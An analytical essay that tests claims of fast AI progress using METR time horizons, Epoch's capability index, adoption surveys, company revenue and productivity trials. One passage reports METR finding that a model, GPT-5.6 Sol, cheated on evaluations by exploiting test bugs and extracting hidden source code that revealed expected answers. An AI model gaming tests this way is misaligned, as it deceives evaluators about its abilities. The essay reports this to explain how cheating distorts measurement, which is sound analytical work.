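The Navier–Stokes result is less clear evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task on its own. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that the agents had followed the same route as he and Alpöge, who were already working on the problem with AI tools. Others accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company denies. If the proof holds, it shows that a large group of agents can complete a very hard argument, but not that they can find the approach themselves.

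None of this measures how fast AI is improving. AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, but outsiders don't know how many the companies attempted, and ten times as many agents might solve more problems without any improvement in the model. Anthropic said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That forecast turned out to be wrong within three months, which is a reason to distrust insiders' forecasts, including cautious ones, but doesn't measure speed either.

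### Task length as a yardstick

The most cited scale for measuring rates is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

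1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon and b says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can run by itself. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

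| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
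| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so they aren't perfectly comparable with the later ones. But no plausible correction would make this series flat, and models have clearly improved at this kind of task.

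Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, mostly its own contacts. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks: they are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

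If every human time is twice what it should be, every true horizon is half the published one, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the trend, and METR can't easily rule that out. As of January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into this one score, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A plain average would be misleading, since few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch therefore estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, choosing the values so that the predicted scores

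1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

come as close as possible to the real ones, where a describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model that does well on hard tests gets a high C even if it never took the easy ones. The index can therefore keep rising after individual tests reach their ceiling, provided that Epoch keeps adding harder ones.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI at its release in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The frontier gained about 9.5 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and about 14 a year from o1 to Astra. The units are arbitrary, but Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that about five points go with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means that the horizon doubles roughly every 130 days.

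Epoch AI tested for a change of trend more formally and found that the index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. It found a similar speed-up on two other measures, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can mark the answers and companies can train models on the marks. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives models no external tools, a setup that recent training has neglected, and Epoch had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest change. I think the acceleration since 2024 is well supported for coding and mathematics but unproven elsewhere.

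It is less clear whether progress has sped up again since then. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Epoch's version has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference in versions or in start dates could by itself explain the 2.4-point gap.

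### Fitting two slopes

Researchers can test for a change of trend by fitting one straight line to the models released before a chosen date and another to those released after it, then comparing the slopes. Time horizons need a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. The reason for choosing the date should come from outside the data, such as companies starting to use a new training method that month. Researchers who instead pick the date by looking for a bend in the chart will usually find one, because random variation produces many apparent bends. They should also move the date several months each way and check whether the speed-up still appears.

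The horizons in the table, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, show why that step matters. The doubling times here come from joining the end points of each period, which is cruder than fitting lines but easier to follow. With the break at GPT-4o, in May 2024, the horizon doubled about every 27 months before the break and every three months after it, a ninefold speed-up. With the break at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine months later, the doubling time falls only from a little under six months to a little under four, a speed-up of about one and a half times. The results differ because the horizon jumped from five minutes to an hour between those two models, and the choice of date determines whether that jump falls in the earlier or the later period. Growth speeds up under both choices, so the finding that it sped up is fairly safe, but the estimate of how much is not.

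Even without a break in the trend, the choice of starting year has a large effect on the estimated doubling time. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting years, on both its old task set and a new one with more long tasks. The yearly growth factors can be calculated from these doubling times, since a quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

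| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth in a year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it would grow from one hour to about 13 hours in two years. If it doubles every 89 days, it would reach about 300 hours. Both doubling times come from the same release, so someone who wants to alarm or reassure an audience can pick the one that suits their purpose.

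The 196-day figure covers the whole period, including the fast recent years, so comparing it with the 89-day figure understates the change. The 89-day figure is based on fewer models, so each one affects it more. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line steeper although the models had not changed. The 2019 figure hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

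In March 2025, METR also tested whether the curve might reach infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve that von Foerster fitted to population. That comparison doesn't include the faster growth later in 2025.

A single model above the trend line is the weakest form of evidence for a speed-up. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it ran a trend test on its own version of the ECI. The slope rose 1.9-fold when the trend was split at Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold when it was split at Opus 4.6, some ten weeks later. The second figure is close to meaningless because the line after the split runs through just two models. Todd thought the jump was more likely to be a fluke, or perhaps the result of an unusually large training run that brought later gains forward, than a lasting acceleration.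 He also noted that Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index and may simply have caught up.

Todd named in advance two signs that would change his mind: an 80% horizon of six hours for Mythos Preview, and further releases above the trend. On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, Mythos Preview reached about four hours, which was short of Todd's threshold but about four times the figure for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend.

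A one-off jump in capability raises the models that share its cause but leaves the rate of improvement unchanged, so telling it apart from a lasting change of pace requires results from later models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. METR's November assessment, which included those models, estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

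### When the test is the problem

A test stops measuring progress once the best models can do nearly all of it. METR's longest task takes people about 30 hours, and METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The usual sign that a test has run out of hard tasks is an interval that stretches far upwards, and this was already visible in February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points to the interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 hours to 66. The low end would mean that Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5, while the high end would mean that the horizon had doubled about every three weeks.

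On tests marked in percent, scores clustered near 100 are the sign of saturation. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so Epoch declared the set saturated. From now on, flat scores on this set will not show whether models are still improving.

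Those two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Correct solutions can count as wrong when the answer key is faulty, so the early score may have been too low. Corrections can't explain most of a rise from 5 percent to nearly 98, but they could easily create or hide a gap of ten points. Running older models on the corrected set, as METR did with its new tasks, would show how much their scores change.

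A model's harness is the software around it that supplies its instructions and tools and manages what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The comparable best scores were 0.5 percent in March and 30 percent in July, so the rise to 62.7 percent is a real advance between models. The further 37 points came from better software around the same model. That gain may matter just as much to a user, but it doesn't belong on a trend line that compares models.

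Changing the harness can also raise or lower a model's measured horizon. When METR switched harnesses, o3's horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of that could be chance, although METR did find that o3 scored significantly better with the old harness.

When a model cheats, its measured result depends on how evaluators score those runs. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and warned that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs with cheating.

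Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs on tasks of a certain length, but 20 of those passes involve cheating. Its success rate is 60 percent if the cheating runs count as passes, 40 percent if they count as failures, and 50 percent (40 of 80) if the evaluator drops them. The same runs therefore put the model's 50% horizon above, below or at that length, depending on the rule. A careful evaluator reports the result under each rule, and a trend that speeds up under only one of them is weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

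More frequent releases can look like faster progress even when the rate of improvement hasn't changed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos Preview two months later, which, as Todd says, feels like an acceleration. At a steady 14 ECI points a year, a company that switched from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every month would gain just over one point per release instead of seven, and the same 14 points over the year.

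Even a careful fit can overstate the pace of progress if the wait between finishing a model and releasing it gets shorter. If a company cuts that wait from six months to three over a year, its public models will show fifteen months of progress in twelve. This effect ends once the wait stops shrinking. Gaps in a series can also be misleading. METR skips some releases for lack of staff, so an empty stretch on its chart doesn't mean that progress paused.

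### Reliability and judgement

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and does not show whether people can rely on a system. He is right that the length of the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent, a figure from before METR's correction, and only one hour at 80 percent. The choice has much less effect on the trend. In METR's curve, the 80 percent horizon equals the 50 percent horizon divided by 4^(1/b), so both double at about the same pace as long as b stays about the same from model to model. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. It has no measurements at 99 percent, which would require many more very short tasks.

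Tasks that call for judgement are a bigger gap in the evidence. METR has begun to test them. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks, including one on rating conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's larger update in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

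Figures from inside the companies show a similar gap. Naam calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real in-house tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from how task length is measured. An in-house expert may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers take for the same task, so the task counts as shorter in the in-house figures. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied. This is the best evidence against a general acceleration, but it doesn't come from a fixed test. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. If the new work was harder,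 the in-house figures understate progress.

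## Testing the claim that AI is spreading fast

Test results don't measure how many people use AI, and survey estimates vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In one, 18 percent of firms used AI. In another, 41 percent of workers used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their jobs. In the third, 78 percent of the workforce had an employer that used AI.

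### What the surveys count

Suppose one firm has 910 employees and uses AI, while nine firms with ten employees each do not. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of employees work at a firm that does. If only 50 people at the large firm use AI themselves, 5 percent of all employees do. American jobs are also concentrated in a small share of firms. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees are under 1 percent of American firms but provide 56 percent of the jobs, and they are also the heaviest users of AI.

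Allen thinks such choices explain most of the disagreement between the three surveys, but I doubt they explain most of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. The 18 percent comes from a survey run by the US Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, reports that the figure is 32 percent when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. The 78 percent comes from business executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) argues that executives know best what their firms use, but also finds that they expect larger productivity gains from AI than workers do. Allen says executives may feel pressure to report using AI, while firms answering the Census Bureau may leave out minor uses. He treats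 the 78 percent as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI.

The choice of sample can matter even more. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its own entrepreneurship programme, and 86 percent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). In the Census Bureau's survey, the figure for firms with fewer than 50 employees is 21 to 24 percent. The definition of a user also makes a large difference. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll for the second quarter of 2026 in which 52 percent of American workers used AI in their jobs, but only 15 percent used it daily.

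### The Census Bureau's changing question

The Census Bureau's survey is the best source on how many American firms use AI. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 firms from a sample of 1.2 million, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). About 20,000 firms reply each time.

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10 percent. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to 17.3 percent. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, points out in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old wording left out finance, sales and customer service, where firms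 use AI heavily, and that software companies could not easily tell whether the question applied to them.

By 26 July 2026 the share had reached 21.8 percent. Under the same question, it had been 17.3 percent 36 weeks earlier, so it rose by about 26 percent. At that pace it would grow by about 40 percent in a full year, which is fast but far from a doubling. Comparing 21.8 percent with the earlier 10 percent would wrongly suggest that adoption more than doubled in under a year, because over 7 of those 12 points appeared when the question changed. At the old pace, actual growth between September and November would have added less than one point.

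The like-for-like series also shows adoption speeding up during 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the Census data, puts adoption at 19.5 percent in early May and 24.6 percent in early October. It rose 2.2 points in the 24 weeks before May's figure and 5.1 points in the 22 weeks after it. Single surveys can swing by more than a point, but that is probably too little to explain the difference.

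The question changed again on 19 October, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Its examples also changed, from items such as machine learning and voice recognition to everyday tasks such as data analysis and marketing. The first two results after the change, 24.2 and 25.0 percent, show no obvious jump, but a careful analyst would still start a new line on the chart at the change.

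Firms have also become good at predicting this growth, and the quick growth of early 2026 did not surprise them. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were using it by then, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. In 2023, firms had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent.

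### Workers, and the comparison with the personal computer

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online since 2024. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of these adults used generative AI and 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs, according to their results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

The figure for work was about the same in November 2025. It rose to 45 percent in May 2026, according to Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026), and then fell back. Each survey covers roughly 3,500 workers, so a simple random sample would seldom move that far by chance. But an online panel has other sources of error, and one low reading is not enough to show that workers are giving up AI. Use outside work grew steadily from 45.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8 percent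 a year later, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026).

Use is much smaller when measured in hours. In August, workers spent 5.3 percent of all working hours using generative AI and saved 2.1 percent by their own estimate. In a 40-hour week, that averages about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved per worker, including those who never use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because it reaches many occupations but fewer than half the workers in most of them.

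In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) find that overall use of generative AI has grown faster than use of the personal computer or the internet did. They measure each technology from its first mass-market product, starting with the IBM PC of August 1981 for personal computers and April 1995 for the internet, when commercial traffic took over from a government-funded network. They also find that generative AI has spread faster at work than the PC did. The lead in overall use is the safer finding, because an earlier version of the paper found that AI and the PC had spread equally fast at work. Between the versions, the estimate of overall use in late 2024 rose from nearly 40 percent to 45 percent.

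In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the comparison with PCs because PCs were expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They also object that counting users ignores how many hours each one spends. I think they are right that the comparison partly reflects the difference in price. It still supports the claim that AI has spread unusually fast, if "spread" means that people have started using it.

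### Why early adoption looks like an explosion

New technologies typically spread along an S-curve. Growth is slow while few people know the product, fastest around the middle, and slow again when only the reluctant are left. In the simplest model, people take up a technology through contact with those who already use it. If s is the share of people using it, then

ds/dt = k·s·(1 − s/L)

where k sets the speed and L is the ceiling, the largest share that will ever use it. While s is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The table shows three technologies that each start with 1 percent of people and at first roughly double every year.

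| Year | Exponential, no ceiling | S-curve, ceiling of 100% | S-curve, ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| 7 | impossible | 56% | 24% |
| 9 | impossible | 84% | 28% |

For the first three years, the differences between the columns are too small for an ordinary survey to detect reliably, even though one technology will eventually reach nearly everyone and another fewer than a third of people. Early adoption figures are therefore a poor guide to where adoption will stop. They also can't show singular growth, since no share can exceed 100 percent. Hours of use and spending per user are less tightly limited, so they would be better signs of a singularity than adoption.

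On an S-curve, percentage growth falls from the start, but the yearly gain in percentage points keeps rising until the halfway mark. A slowdown in that gain is therefore a better sign of a coming plateau than a fall in percentage growth. In the Census series, the gain was still rising in October.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote in October that "It feels like we're at the top of the S-curve", where adoption levels off, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI had risen by only 0.62 percentage points in September, to 55.9 percent. But that pace is more than 7 points a year, close to the Census rate, so it is weak evidence of a plateau. Ramp's customers also took up AI earlier than American firms in general, and may reach their ceiling earlier.

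An earlier report of a peak turned out to be wrong. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show use by the largest firms slipping from about 14 percent to 12 percent. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, use by firms of that size, as measured by the broader question, had climbed from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October.

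### Users and revenue, as the companies report them

OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users covers the whole world, but nobody outside the company audits it. The company reported 900 million in February 2026, about one person in nine. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Are AI’s Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion by the end of 2025. He also cites estimates from Apptopia, an analytics firm, that the number of people using chatbots each day fell in four of the five months to April. The American surveys show use outside work rising in the same period, which is compatible with a fall in daily users if the newcomers use AI only now and then.

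Todd prefers revenue because it is the hardest measure to manipulate. A company that pays more for AI is probably getting something more useful. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

The usual revenue figure is a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a year. The simplest version multiplies one month's revenue by twelve. *The State of AI, 2026* (Alberto, 2026) points out that if a big client leaves the next month, the figure still includes twelve months of that client's payments. According to Clubic's *Accueil mitigé de GPT-6.2*, OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a twelve-month projection of recent use.

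In late September 2026, press reports based on unnamed sources put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) recounts that the reported figure changed to about $50 billion in October, with the difference attributed to partners' gross revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later confirmed that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. In December, the Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target.

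Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic gave the figure to investors before selling shares to the public. It is more reliable than a run rate because it covers a completed quarter, though companies don't normally have quarterly accounts audited. Growth slowed to 45 percent over the quarter, from 140 percent earlier in the year by Bloomberg Opinion's count in *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026).

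The economist Robin Hanson writes on his blog Overcoming Bias that AI companies' revenue has "plateaued". Two months of thinly sourced figures support this for OpenAI, but Anthropic's revenue is still growing 45 percent a quarter, which would multiply it more than fourfold in a year. Anthropic's growth has stopped accelerating, at least for now. Todd asked in the spring whether the company would keep growing tenfold a year or slow towards OpenAI's three- or fourfold, and by the third quarter its growth had slowed most of the way to that rate.

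AI use can double while revenue stays flat if the price halves. Something like this happened among Ramp's customers in August and September. Their spending on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge, barely grew, while the number of tokens they used kept climbing. Kharazian attributes this mainly to falling prices. Customers are also moving to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. In a September survey of 200 firms, these models accounted for more than a third of companies' token use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. Most of that use doesn't show up in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

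Revenue can also grow quickly without AI spreading much. Among the more than 70,000 American businesses whose payments Ramp tracks, 1 percent account for 80 percent of spending on the two companies. Freedom Bunker says that two customers, probably the makers of two AI coding tools, supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It argues that some of this revenue is circular, because the same investors fund both Anthropic and Cursor, one of the two likely customers.

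### What adoption shows about usefulness

When people keep using and paying for a tool, they probably get something from it, but adoption is much weaker evidence of how much they get. Some use isn't meant to produce anything. Alberto describes engineers running AI agents just to climb their employer's rankings of who uses AI most. He also reports that Uber capped monthly spending on tokens after its staff used up the 2026 budget by April.

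In the Goldman Sachs survey that The Tribune reports, 93 percent of the owners who used AI said it had helped their business, but only 18 percent had built it fully into their core operations. The first figure doesn't measure how much AI helped, so an owner who saves an hour a month counts the same as one whose whole business has changed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries and, according to TechInformed, found no consistent match.

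That doesn't show that AI is useless, though. An industry's figures include firms that barely use AI, so gains at the firms that use it more may not show up. Competition can also push firms to pass savings on to customers, so AI can be useful without raising profits.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI more broadly also do better commercially, which is some evidence that AI helps them. But successful firms can better afford to experiment, so their success may explain their broader use of AI. Most firms in the study still made limited use of it. Of those using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, and only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it.

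### How fast organisations can change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect shallow use to last a long time. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and diffusion, in which people and firms learn to work with the products. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change. Their main example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy in the same way, over decades. Hanson also expects the transformation to take decades, even if AI soon improves itself explosively at mathematics and coding, because he doubts that those skills would help it learn most other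 jobs much faster.

The main reply is that firms may need to reorganise far less for AI agents than they did for motors. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that today's models take a lot of work to fit into a company, but that a "drop-in remote worker" would not. It would use the same software, documents and messages as a human colleague, so a firm could take it on much like a new employee. Aschenbrenner concludes that the economic effect could arrive suddenly.

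The argument depends on how much checking the agent needs. A reader of Hanson's blog gives the example of a programmer who uses AI to rewrite part of a company's code so that it runs three times faster. The change might never be adopted, because colleagues would have to understand, test and trust it. Firms also check new employees' work, but they can check less as trust grows, and an agent that makes odd mistakes earns trust slowly. Another reader replies that it is too early to expect visible results, because senior managers began to adapt only about six months ago and have not yet completed an annual round of hiring plans. This reader expects young companies to move first.

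New companies could help settle the dispute, because they don't have to reorganise to use AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms built around agents should pull well ahead while established ones lag for years. If Aschenbrenner is right, established firms should catch up soon after capable agents go on sale. So far, the median venture-backed start-up in Ramp's data spends $76 per employee per month on AI, more than ten times as much as the median firm owned by private equity. That fits the first prediction, but start-ups also have investors' money to spend, and Ramp's spending figures don't measure output.

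## Testing the claim that AI speeds up researchers' work

The companies that build AI also use it heavily. Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase grew from a few percent in February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

That share measures how much of the code AI wrote, not how much faster the work went. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If she still does, and AI writes 400 more, AI's share is 80 percent and her total output has grown fivefold. If AI instead writes 80 of the 100 lines and she spends the time she saves on checking, AI's share is still 80 percent, but her total output hasn't changed.

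### From code to finished work

AI's contribution can be measured by the share of code it writes, how fast a person completes a task, how much that person gets done overall, or how much finished work the team delivers. A large effect on one measure can become a small one on the next, because each successive measure includes more work that AI may not speed up. For example, a team whose members all write more code still has to review, test and release it.

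A simple formula shows how much gets lost. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of that time s times faster. That part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, says that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so it is 1.56 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 60 percent of the work would remain, and the whole job would be only about 1.67 times faster.

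| Share of time affected (p) | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 52 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.64 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 14.6 | 20 |

Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further adds little to a researcher's overall speed, but extending the tenfold gain from 40 to 80 percent of the researcher's time more than doubles it.

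The share p is the fraction of working time that coding took before AI arrived, so Anthropic's figure of 80 percent, which is a share of code, can't be used for p. The coding speedup s has to include the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its output. If AI writes the code in a tenth of the old time but checking takes another three tenths, coding is only 2.5 times faster, and with p at 40 percent the whole job is 1.32 times faster.

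The 52 in the table is Anthropic's most striking figure for a single task, which is speeding up code that trains an AI model. The company regularly tests its models on this task. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

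The 52-fold speed-up is in how fast the finished program runs. It is evidence about capability, but it doesn't show how much time a researcher saves. The code also had plenty of room for improvement, since a person can make it four times faster in a working day. The programs that Anthropic uses for its large training runs probably have much less, because specialists have already tuned them.

### Trials that assign AI by chance

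The strongest evidence on uplift comes from experiments that randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, because randomization tends to even out other differences. Records of the same people before and after they adopt AI are weaker, since other things change over the same months. Comparing users with non-users is weaker still, because keen and productive people often adopt AI first. People's own estimates depend on their guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. The share of code written by AI includes no comparison with work done without it.

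*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

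The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40 percent.

The slowdown finding is out of date, because the programmers used tools that are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured matters more today, because so much of the newer evidence consists of people's beliefs.

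METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18 percent less time, meaning they worked about 1.2 times as fast, and took the new programmers 4 percent less time (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning group and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new one.

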